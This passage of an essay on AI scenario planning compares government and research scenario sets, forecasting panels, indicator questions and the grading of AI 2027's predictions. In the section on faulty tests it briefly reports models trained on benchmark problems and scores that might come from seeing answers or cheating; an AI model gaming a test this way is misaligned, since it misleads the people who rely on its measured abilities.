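Five of the eight combinations remain, but neither rule is logically necessary. Governments might race because they fear that automated research is coming. In the British scenario Open Frontier, AI research is only partly automated and the world is split into American and Chinese spheres of influence, which is close to what the first rule excludes.

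The second rule is odder because it drops the row most like the present, the top one, in which AI doesn't transform research and nobody has solved alignment. It keeps the row in which AI doesn't transform research but somebody solves alignment. The centre's reasoning supports merging the two rows into one future that leaves open whether anyone solves alignment. That would also leave five futures, without implying that slow progress comes with a solution to alignment.

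The centre's nine factors give 512 combinations. It lists four consistency rules, which together would leave 210. The centre then narrowed these to about ten broad types by grouping similar futures and judging which ones policymakers most needed. It acknowledges that it dropped some combinations because they were less relevant.

Anyone who copies the method should test the rules on a few cases before applying them to hundreds. The centre says it wanted to keep futures in which people misuse powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and drop those in which they don't. But its written rule excludes the combination of open-weight models and failed safeguards, which is the case it wanted to keep. Applying that rule in a spreadsheet would wrongly remove a quarter of the combinations.

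### Choosing the factors

The centre started with 25 factors and kept the nine it considered most independent of one another. It dropped "upstream" factors, such as a global economic crisis, that matter mainly because they change something else on the list, and "downstream" ones, such as job losses, that depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The British office, by contrast, gave jobs their own scale.

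The centre's choice suits people who want to know which events will shape AI, because a list full of consequences would repeat the same information. But a labour ministry needs to know the consequences, and the two middle British scenarios suggest that capability alone doesn't determine them.

If the factors were completely independent, any value of one could occur with any value of another, and the consistency check would be pointless. Even the centre's nine factors are not fully independent, since its first rule makes a government race depend on automated research. Planners need factors that each add different information but are related enough that some combinations can be ruled out.

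The finished scenarios also differ. The British ones mostly describe the world in 2030, with a short outlook to 2040. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the centre's scenarios, which its team drafted year by year. Several begin with the same events and split at a decisive moment. The set ranges from a plateau in capability to a takeoff, with company dominance, diplomacy and an arms race in between. Outside experts objected that rivalry need not lead to open conflict, so the team gave the arms race a second ending, a lasting standoff, alongside the one that leads to war.

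The centre also quantified its scenarios. The computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the plateau scenario and 3.5-fold in the takeoff scenario. The team considers the differences between scenarios more informative than any single figure.

The sets aren't independent, so their similarities are weak evidence that they cover the right futures. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the policy researcher Hamish Hobbs advised both the centre and the 2026 British project. Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project commented on the centre's drafts, and the centre's staff exchanged criticism with other scenario writers in a study group founded by the research organisation Convergence Analysis. Such exchanges probably improve each set, but they can lead them all to miss the same possibilities.

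### Why planners refuse to give likelihoods

Neither team says how likely its scenarios are. The Centre for Future Generations considered it but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously and think about the decisions that could lead to it. The British office treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its work. It argues that under deep uncertainty, when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, collecting more data or calculating probabilities won't resolve the uncertainty.

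The office also states that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and that the real future will include elements of each or begin as one and turn into another. No ordinary outcome can therefore refute the set as a whole. If 2030 brings slow progress, large job losses and close international cooperation, none of the scenarios will match, but the office could truthfully say that it had predicted a mixture.

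The scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that officials can use them to test their own proposals. In the 2023 set, the office called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so none of those scenarios is plausible if read literally. A probability for one of them would have to mean the chance of that future if the government did nothing new.

The planners argue that a plan should work in every scenario, so nobody needs to know which one is coming. The office recommends "stress testing", in which officials test a proposed policy against all five scenarios, note where it fails and who gets hurt, and look for changes that would help in several of them. Some general measures looked useful in every scenario in the 2023 set: teaching people to use AI safely, reducing bias in AI systems and cooperating with other countries.

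This is a good defence when robust policies are cheap, but it fails when protection costs money and helps in only some futures. Suppose a ministry could spend £1 billion on a system to pay emergency support to people who lose their jobs. The system would save £8 billion in Transformation Economy or Take-Off, and nothing in the other three scenarios. If every plan had to survive every scenario, the ministry would have reason to build the system, but it would have the same reason to pay for protection against anything a planner can imagine. The system is worth its cost if the two scenarios together have more than a 12.5% chance. The ministry doesn't need an exact probability, but it does need to judge whether the chance is above that figure.

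Planners who don't assign probabilities to their scenarios still judge likelihood when they choose which ones to include. If they include Take-Off, they have judged it likely enough to deserve attention. That choice affects decisions, because a cautious minister who prepares for the worst case in the set will act differently depending on whether Take-Off is in it.

The office states some judgements of likelihood more openly. Its 2023 report describes superintelligence as a "wildcard", possible but not likely by 2030. In 2026 it found that a few companies will probably keep dominating the most advanced AI, which counts against the Open Frontier scenario, where many companies and countries compete at that level.

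People who use the set have to make such judgements too. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios for its own planning. It wanted to know how the health system would cope with advanced AI, so it treated such AI as a given and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That is a sensible way to study strain on hospitals, but testing a plan only in those three scenarios wouldn't show that it could waste a lot of money if progress slows.

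Writers of a set of scenarios can also give probabilities for some of the events in them. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with AI risk) wrote four scenarios for 2030, then held a workshop where about 20 forecasters and specialists answered related questions. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers warn against treating the medians as authoritative.

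### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute went further and asked its panel about the scenarios themselves (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panellists considered three descriptions of what AI could do cheaply and reliably at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone had adopted it. The descriptions were labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. The panellists forecast what share of the panel would choose each description as the best match, rather than how likely each one was.

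*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the slow scenario in full. In it, AI is "a capable assisting technology for humans". It can resolve most customer complaints and do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. It writes respectable short stories, but people still have to rewrite its novels heavily. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people. No car can drive itself everywhere.

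In the rapid scenario, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes it, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. It outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario lies between the two extremes.

| Scenario | Share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose it |
|---|---|
| Slow | 28% |
| Moderate | 49%, the remainder |
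| Rapid | 23% |

The shares add up to 100% because each panellist will choose exactly one scenario. They would equal the average expert's probabilities only if the whole panel would agree once the outcome was known and each forecaster reported the average share across possible outcomes. Suppose an expert sees a 60% chance that progress is clearly slow, so that every panellist chooses "slow", and a 40% chance that none do. The average share for "slow" is 60%, which matches her probability. But if she reports the most likely share, she will answer 100%.

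*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* also objects to the range of scenarios. The critic considers even the slow scenario nearly AGI, and would have started with a future in which progress more or less stops. Offering nothing slower may have led the experts to expect more progress. One of the survey report's authors replied that the slow scenario also covers anything slower, because panellists choose the best match. He added that a longer list would have made the survey more burdensome, which lowers the quality of answers. Some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

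The reply shows that every future fits a scenario in the set, but it doesn't rule out the effect that worries the critic. The critic points out that measuring this effect requires asking the question in at least two ways. The institute has promised to test how wording affects its results.

Bundling predictions may cause more trouble in 2030. METR's tests suggest that by early 2026 AI could do much of the programming described in the slow scenario, although success rates on real work at OpenAI and Google were lower. The critic notes that Metaculus forecasters did not expect household robots like those in the scenario until mid-2032. If AI can do years of research in weeks by 2030 but still can't load a dishwasher, panellists will have to decide which matters more without guidance from the question.

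The Forecasting Research Institute has since also asked panellists when the rapid scenario would arrive, in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026). The answers can be used to distinguish someone who thinks it will never happen from someone who expects it in 2032.

### What a set needs before its probabilities add up

Probabilities for a set of scenarios should add up to 100% only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every possible outcome, if necessary with one called "anything else". The scenarios also have to refer to the same date and make the same assumptions about what governments do. The forecaster needs a rule that assigns each borderline case to one scenario.

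The British set fails most of these conditions, but it is fairly easy to turn into one that meets them. The forecaster can sort futures by just two of the six factors, capability and job displacement. For capability, she widens the three trajectories until there are no gaps between them. For displacement, she splits the scores into two groups, 1 to 2 and 3 to 5. This gives six boxes, with each of the five scenarios in a different one. The probabilities below are invented, and they assume no new action by the British government.

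| Capability in 2030 | Chance of this capability | Low displacement | High displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trajectory | 35% | 28% (Slow Burn) | 7% (Open Frontier) |
| Second trajectory | 45% | 27% (Augmented Growth) | 18% (Transformation Economy) |
| Third trajectory | 20% | 4% (no scenario) | 16% (Take-Off) |

The forecaster first estimated the chance of each trajectory, then the chance of high displacement within it (20%, 40% and 80%). The six resulting probabilities add up to 100%. This order also helps her avoid the mistake of Tetlock's experts, who raised the probability of one outcome without lowering the others.

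The table also shows that no British scenario combines extremely capable AI with little job displacement, although the office acknowledges that high cost or legal barriers could keep such AI out of most workplaces. A planner who sees this gap might still decide that a 4% chance doesn't justify writing a sixth scenario.

Each probability applies to everything a box covers, not just the story written for it. The 28% for Slow Burn's box is the chance of slow progress with few job losses. The story is one example of that outcome, and it also includes a market crash in 2028, voters' distrust of AI and a narrowing American lead over China. The chance of all those details happening together is far below 28%. A future without the crash could still fall in the same box.

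The ministry can use the boxes to decide whether to build its emergency support system. Transformation Economy and Take-Off have a combined probability of 34% in this table, well above the 12.5% at which the system pays for itself. Even if the true probability is only half the forecaster's estimate, or 17%, the ministry should still build the system.

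## Turning a scenario into questions that events can answer

A forecaster who assigns probabilities to a set of scenarios needs to revise them as events unfold. To do this fairly, she should decide in advance which events would favour which scenario, because afterwards almost any news can seem to support the one she already prefers. She can then write each event as a question with a date and a rule for answering it.

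### From requirements to dated questions

The first step is to list what the scenario requires at each date, and the second is to remove whatever people would also expect under its rivals. The table applies both steps to a broad version of the 2032 example, called A, in which AGI arrives by the end of 2032 because AI automates AI research. In its rival, B, progress slows after 2027, and AGI requires a new method that nobody finds before 2040.

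| By the end of | What A requires | Is it unlikely in B? | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI companies keep buying more chips | No, because they would take years to lose confidence | No |
| 2028 | AI writes nearly all of the leading company's code | No, because this was almost true in 2026 | No |
| 2029 | AI finishes several-week software projects without help | Yes | Yes |
| 2029 | AI does more than half of one company's AI research | Yes | Yes |
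| 2031 | AI does a day of accounting for less than an accountant's pay | Only if the work is good | Yes, if specialists check the work |

The forecaster then turns each remaining requirement into a question that a stranger could answer. For the software projects, she might write:

> Will the testing organisation named below report by 31 December 2029 that one AI system, without help, completed at least 80% of a set of unpublished software projects, each of which takes a skilled programmer at least 120 hours?

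### What one answer does to the probabilities

Suppose she gives A a 30% chance and B a 70% chance, and ignores all other futures. If A is right, she puts the chance of a yes to this question at only 60%, because the company might reach the milestone a year late or keep its system secret. If B is right, she puts it at 15%. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, she would expect the following.

| Answer | Futures where A is right | Futures where B is right | Chance of A after this answer |
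|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 180 | 105 | 180/285, or 63% |
| No | 120 | 595 | 120/715, or 17% |

A yes more than doubles the chance of A, but it is far from proof, because 105 of the 285 futures with a yes come from B. Her estimates after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely each answer is, average to the original 30%. So if she expects the answer to raise her estimate on average, she should raise it now.

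The next table compares this question with three others. The last column gives the share of her uncertainty about A that she can expect the answer to remove. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is highest when she puts A at 50% and zero when she is sure.

| Indicator | Chance if A is right | Chance if B is right | A after a yes | A after a no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finishes several-week projects by the end of 2029 | 60% | 15% | 63% | 17% | 16% |
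| AI companies' revenue grows in 2027 | 95% | 95% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| AI companies' revenue doubles by the end of 2028 | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% | 0.6% |
| A company replaces all its researchers with AI by the end of 2028 | 5% | 0.1% | 96% | 29% | 2.6% |

She learns nothing from the second indicator, because both scenarios predict it equally strongly. The third is worth watching even though it is expected, because she would learn a lot if it didn't happen. The last would nearly settle the matter, but she will probably never see it.

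Several indicators together can provide less evidence than they seem to. A yes to a second question with the same 60% and 15% would raise A from 63% to 87%, but only if it gave independent evidence. AI that finishes several-week projects would probably also do much of a company's research, whichever scenario is right. If the second yes always followed the first, she would learn nothing more from it and should stay at 63%. Questions about different parts of the scenario are therefore better than five questions about the same part.

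### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute looked systematically for informative questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on short-term forecasting questions.

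Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee estimated the chance of extinction, then thought of events that were at least 10% likely by an early date, often 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. She picked the best one and said what her estimate would be if it happened. Then she did the same for a later date, assuming the first event had occurred. The result is a conditional tree, a chain of events with a revised probability at each branch. Staff at the institute turned the ideas into 75 exact questions, since few of the experts had much practice writing them.

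Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used their answers to help choose a much smaller set. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of these, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. From these estimates, McCaslin and colleagues calculated the share of uncertainty removed, as in the last column above. They did the same for ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events.

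| Question | Where it came from | Uncertainty about extinction removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI says by mid-2027 that it has solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
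| AI buys goods for companies on its own by 2030 | Interviews | 0.02% |
| A language model does well at chess | Platforms | 0.00% |

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions due later, those from the interviews were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the interviews. The superforecasters who helped filter the 75 questions also judged the final set, while the platform questions were popular ones that nobody had chosen for how informative they were about extinction. The researchers deliberately included two interview questions from the bottom half of the filtering round, and one, about AI buying goods, did worse than most of the platform questions. Some of the ninefold advantage may therefore come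 from the filtering, which a platform could copy without interviewing anybody.

The scores also measure only how much people expect to learn, and nobody will know before 2030 whether they change their minds as they predicted. With so few judges, one person's strong opinion could move a question to the top, and this helped the question about AI shutting people out. Many forecasters at first broke the conjunction rule by giving numbers that made extinction together with the event more likely than extinction alone. The survey software flagged such answers and prompted forecasters for new ones.

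Two lessons from the interviews apply to any scenario. People tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events, so the staff sometimes removed conditions from a question to make a yes more likely. The interviewers also worked forwards from the earliest date, and they suspect that people would have named different events if they had started from the latest. A writer can easily try both orders.

Indicators that convince one group may not convince another. A question about whether anyone will have built an aligned AGI by 2070 was the most informative one for experts worried about AI, but it ranked only seventh of 13 for the superforecasters, who on average put the risk of extinction at 0.25%. In another of the institute's studies, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, worried and sceptical forecasters worked together to find questions that would narrow their disagreement. The sceptics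 mostly wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated and gave little weight to theoretical arguments. One of the best questions with an answer by 2030 was whether AI would show such abilities, but the forecasters expected the answer to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5%. Near-term questions should work better for a scenario that ends in 2032, because more of its events will have happened by the time the questions are answered.

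Someone who disagrees with a scenario can also reuse its indicators. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's list of events and filling in one's own probabilities, because correcting a flawed model is easier than building a new one.

### Questions about policy

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports on a shorter exercise, a two-day workshop that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute organised around their four scenarios for 2030. The scenarios differed in how fast AI took off and in whether companies and countries cooperated. Experts named and ranked developments that would push the world towards each scenario. For roughly the twenty most important, they listed government policies and agreements between companies that might make a difference, and wrote forecasting questions.

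In one group's story, for example, terrorists in 2026 use a language model to find or fake compromising material about politicians in five countries. The outcry leads to a lasting pause under a treaty that bans training runs above roughly 10^28 FLOP. Signs of this future would be a disaster that frightens governments, followed by chips that officials can track and shut down remotely.

The participants were most hopeful about export controls on AI models and about restrictions on API access (the connection through which other software uses a model), meant to block requests that could lead AI to improve itself. They thought meaningful American action was unlikely soon. They also forecast how hardware policy would affect the number of developers at the forefront in 2030, meaning those within a factor of ten of the training compute used for the first transformative AI. According to Metaculus,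 the chance of more than ten such developers was 51% in one case and 68% in the other.

A conditional forecast shows what to expect if a government adopts a policy. Cases where a government adopts it may differ from the rest in other ways, so the 17-point difference may not be the effect of hardware policy. For example, a government is more likely to pass a strict AI law if AI is already advancing fast. In the invented case below, AI has a 40% chance of advancing fast, and the law makes AGI by 2032 ten points less likely whether or not AI is advancing fast.

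| | If AI is advancing fast | If AI is advancing slowly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of AGI by 2032 with the law | 70% | 5% | 57% |
| Chance of AGI by 2032 without the law | 80% | 15% | 30% |

Passing the law in every case would lower the chance of AGI from 41% to 31%. But a forecaster who answers both conditional questions correctly will give a 57% chance with the law and 30% without it, and a minister who reads only those two numbers will think the law brings AGI closer. The forecast is higher with the law because 80% of the worlds where it passes are ones where AI was advancing fast anyway.

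One remedy is to ask the questions separately for each level of progress, as measured shortly before the vote. In this example that gives 70% against 80%, which is the right comparison. This works less well if legislators know something that the measure leaves out, such as a secret test result. Another remedy is to compare worlds where the law barely passes with worlds where it barely fails, since these should otherwise be much alike. But most vote results would then void the question, which gives forecasters less reason to spend time on it. The conditional trees don't establish cause either, because the researchers did not require an indicator to cause the outcome, so preventing an indicator event won't necessarily make extinction less likely.

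### Triggers for governments

Sarma and colleagues say two signs in the 2032 example should trigger governments to revise their plans: multiweek software projects and the automation of more than half of AI research. Neither is precise enough yet to serve as a question. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 but wrote more than 90% of its code, so whether the company had met the second trigger would depend on which measure was used.

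Policies on jobs can wait longer than security measures, until employment or wages measurably change. But Sarma and colleagues add that governments need years to prepare the retraining and benefits they would then use. Other indicators on their list help settle disputes between forecasters. For instance, if increasingly expensive training runs stopped improving results on unfamiliar problems, people who think AGI needs a new method would have a stronger case.

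Although they call them triggers, they warn against "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests that were supposed to last for years, and no single milestone of this kind changed policy dramatically. People struggle to set a threshold in advance and then argue about what it means once AI crosses it. This is a good reason not to tie a law to one test score, but an official who has committed to nothing can always find a reason to wait. A government could instead promise a review within, say, 60 days after a question is answered yes, and decide in advance who will carry it out and which plans they must reconsider.

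### Question series built on *AI 2027*

Forecasting sites have turned *AI 2027* into questions. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a Metaculus series on 12 June 2025, about ten weeks after the scenario came out. The series covers AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. The scenario's authors commented on the questions. In July 2026 Metaculus listed 16 questions in the series. The site also has questions about two more hopeful futures, one where people get most of the benefits from AI tools without building AGI and one where decentralised development concentrates on defensive technology. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs the extinction question with four of the most informative indicators from the interviews.

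The AI Futures Project runs a yearly survey. Its survey for 2026, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, asks readers to record their predictions about the developments the project considers most important to track, so that they can later compare their predictions with events.

The Manifold market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* covers several of the scenario's claims. At one point traders gave a 70% chance that the leading company would reach $45 billion in annual revenue, a 67% chance that the mainstream view of AI would shift from possible hype to "the next big thing", and a 13% chance that China would nationalise AI research. The shift in opinion is a poor indicator because it would fit almost any scenario in which AI keeps improving, and two honest judges could disagree about whether it had happened.

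Even for the clearer claims, a market price gives readers only part of what they need to update their belief in a scenario. If traders think high revenue has a 70% chance, readers still don't know how likely it would be if *AI 2027* were broadly right, or how likely if it were wrong. A series of questions would be more useful if its writers asked supporters of the scenario and supporters of a rival scenario for separate forecasts, and published them together before the answers were known.

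### Faulty tests and hidden evidence

Many questions rely on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI, but benchmarks become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a set of questions from 57 subjects on which human experts score about 90%. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, so the test could hardly be used to distinguish them. Scores may also have been too high from the start. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 guessed it correctly 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test in training.

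A benchmark can also turn out to be faulty after people have forecast it. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave an 85% chance that an AI system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by the end of August 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the test's 500 problems. It reported that at least 59.4% of those it audited, or at least 82 problems (16% of the whole test), had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. A model that scored over 90% would have to pass more than 30 of these faulty problems, and it might do so because it had seen the answers. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the test's problems. A score over 90% would still make the forecast correct, but it would be weaker evidence of programming skill than Khoja had in mind.

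To guard against this, the question writer should specify which version of a test counts and what happens if its makers correct or withdraw it. Unpublished problems help if they really are secret. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, mathematicians who wrote problems for it did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

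For other questions, only a company can see the evidence. The person who runs the Manifold market on *AI 2027* leaves out claims that nobody could settle accurately, such as whether OpenAI has a secret system. This is fair to the traders, but much of the scenario's plot takes place inside one company, where outsiders would struggle to check it. Even METR, with its unusual access to Anthropic, could publish only part of what it found.

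When companies can hide their best systems, a no is much weaker evidence against a fast scenario. In the question about software projects, the 60% and 15% could come from a 90% chance that the system exists if A is right, a 22.5% chance if B is right, and a two-thirds chance in either case that outsiders find out about it. If outsiders always found out, a yes would still raise A to 63%, but a no would lower it to 5% instead of 17%. Sarma and colleagues want companies to measure the automation of their research in standard formats that they could later share with regulators or trusted evaluators. Until companies do this, forecasters should treat a no about a secretive company with caution.

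A question can also have a clear answer but fail to test what matters in the scenario. *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* (2025) is a Manifold market on whether AI will be better than any human at coding by January 2027. After trading began, its creator clarified that AI must be able to replace any human developer in all technical work except work specific to AI research. This clarification makes the market easier to judge, but it excludes the work that drives the plot of *AI 2027*.

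In a similar case from the conditional trees, one expert suggested watching for AI systems that help to develop AI systems by 2026. The staff turned this into a question that would be answered yes if at least two of three things happened: AI alone writes three review articles that appear in reasonably prominent academic journals, AI alone writes three apps in commercial use, or more than 70% of leading mechanical engineers say they couldn't do their current research without AI. All three could happen even if AI contributed nothing to AI research, and none would have to happen even if AI did most of the AI research at some company.

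Before choosing the final wording, the staff would imagine how a question could wrongly resolve yes or no, which was a sensible way to catch such problems. The question about several-week projects could wrongly resolve yes if a company had trained its system on very similar projects, so the testing organisation should write new ones after the system is finished. It could wrongly resolve no if a company refused the test, in which case the question should be void, as in the draft criterion for AGI in 2027.

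## Grading scenarios after the fact

Once the dates in a scenario have passed, graders can compare its claims with what happened, as they have for both of Kokotajlo's scenarios, "What 2026 Looks Like" and *AI 2027*. The grades depend heavily on who the graders are, which claims they count and how they average the results.

### How "What 2026 Looks Like" did

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outsider picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 from the earlier scenario and gave each 2 points if it was right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was wrong.

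| Predictions for | Right | Ambiguous or near miss | Wrong | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All three years | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

The bottom row uses the yearly figures because the post's addition is wrong. Accuracy fell each year, as expected when each year of the story builds on earlier guesses. The grader had the impression that technical predictions were more accurate than those about society.

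In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviews Kokotajlo about the scenario for the magazine *Asterisk* and calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate". The table below combines verdicts from the post and the interview.

| Prediction | For | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies earn back their training costs within about a year | 2023 | Hit |
| The largest training run uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2024 | Hit, since xAI's Grok-2 used about 3 × 10^25 |
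| Developers get better answers by letting AI systems run for longer, not by making them bigger | 2025 | Hit |
| The age of the AI assistant begins | 2026 | Hit |
| Hype fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | 2024 | Miss |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Miss |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into rival camps | 2024–2026 | Mostly a miss |
| Companies train assistants on video games | 2025 | Miss |

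The prediction about factories was far off. Seven new chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seem able to make chips useful for AI, and none can make the most advanced kind. Kokotajlo told Collier that he should also have done some calculations about video games, which are expensive for AI to process and would bring in little extra revenue. Some of his other predictions were too cautious. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he says billions already do.

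The two graders disagree about one of the scenario's boldest claims, that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. The outside grader counts it among the three most impressive hits. Collier counts it as a miss because some companies did train bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. Both verdicts are defensible because he never specified how much bigger a model had to be to count.

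To reward bold predictions, the outside grader also multiplied each prediction's points by its difficulty, from 1 for common knowledge to 5 for a claim with no trend to support it. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov scored 2.50 in an earlier report by another group, but the grader acknowledges that the comparison is unfair because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average. The scale also rewards guessing. Someone who made only difficulty 5 claims and got a third of them right would average 3.33, almost the same as Kokotajlo.

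This grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, so even this outside check was not fully independent.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

The most detailed grades for *AI 2027* come from two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026). Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* measures how fast events move compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means they take twice as long as predicted.

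OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, an AI company is worth $500 billion by June, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives a pace between 0.33 and 0.5, or roughly 0.4.

Forecasts of test scores can be easier to grade by comparing the actual gain with the predicted gain. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The score rose 2.5 points instead of 13, about 0.2 times the predicted pace, although faulty problems in the test made 85% hard to reach without cheating.

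Other predictions were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Compute grew mostly on schedule, though probably no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The top American companies were zero to two months apart in the race, instead of three to nine as in the scenario.

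The speed-up of AI research was behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters now think AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed. As a result, their estimate of the speed-up at the end of 2025 is about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario. The scenario was wrong about the starting level, but that error is weak evidence of how fast the speed-up grew during the year.

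Time horizons received two grades. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as predicted by a central curve from the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as predicted by the faulty graph the team had shared. The curve is the better baseline for testing the model, while the graph is better for testing what the public was told to expect. A writer who chooses the baseline afterwards can report either that growth was on schedule or that it was about a third slower than predicted.

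Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace in February 2026 at about 65%. Their averages across categories ranged from 58% to 66%. The mean and median of the individual predictions were higher, at 75% and 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which had mostly kept pace.

Rough arithmetic shows how the weights change the result. If the seven compute predictions averaged exactly 1, the other eight must have averaged 0.53 to give a mean of 0.75. Suppose those eight fell into four categories, each averaging 0.53. Weighting all five categories equally then gives a mean of (1 + 4 × 0.53)/5, or 0.62.

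*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* defends averaging by category in a footnote, on the grounds that the forecasters' main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute. This is a good reason, and the choice lowered their grade, so it wasn't self-serving. But it affects the forecast's dates. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff, which fills 2027 in the story, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 84%, from about May 2027 to July 2028.

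In July 2026 they added a note that newer data suggested a pace of about 75%. In August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%, depending on which predictions they included and how they averaged them. The list of predictions had changed by then. The August grading left out the compute predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the miss on SWE-bench. Without a score for the same list on both dates, readers can't tell how much of the increase reflects faster progress rather than the changed list.

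The largest numerical error in August was about public attention, which had not risen in the survey the team had chosen to measure it. The team wonders whether it picked the wrong survey, since AI seems much more prominent than it did a year earlier. That may be true, but the writers would have had less reason to doubt the survey if it had matched their forecast. In the story's chapter "China Wakes Up", China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026, and the team concedes that this doesn't seem to have happened. The team considers the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate.

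The team also uses the pace to forecast the arrival of the automated coder, which would come in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier partly for this reason. In November, the team estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario, so a single pace can hide large differences between its parts.

Outsiders' verdicts vary even more. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* argues that AI safety problems arrived earlier than in the scenario. By contrast, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, judges the scenario's task lengths far too long for real work, though he grants that forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate".

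### How other forecasters did

The AI 2025 survey can be compared with *AI 2027* because it was done shortly before the scenario came out. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that 421 people answered the survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, their combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention.

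Survey respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%, so *AI 2027* was not alone in being too optimistic about that test. The scenario predicted revenue better than the survey did. Its figure for one company was slightly low, while the respondents' figure for the AGI companies combined was about half the actual total. The comparison somewhat favours the scenario, because its writers had over two months more information. Ajeya Cotra, who scored her own answers on Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

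The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded its own predictions since 2018. Of 59 predictions in the 2018 to 2024 editions, 31 were hits (53%), 8 were partly right and 20 were misses. With half credit for the partly right ones, the score is 59%. The ten predictions from 2025 scored 45% on the same basis, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

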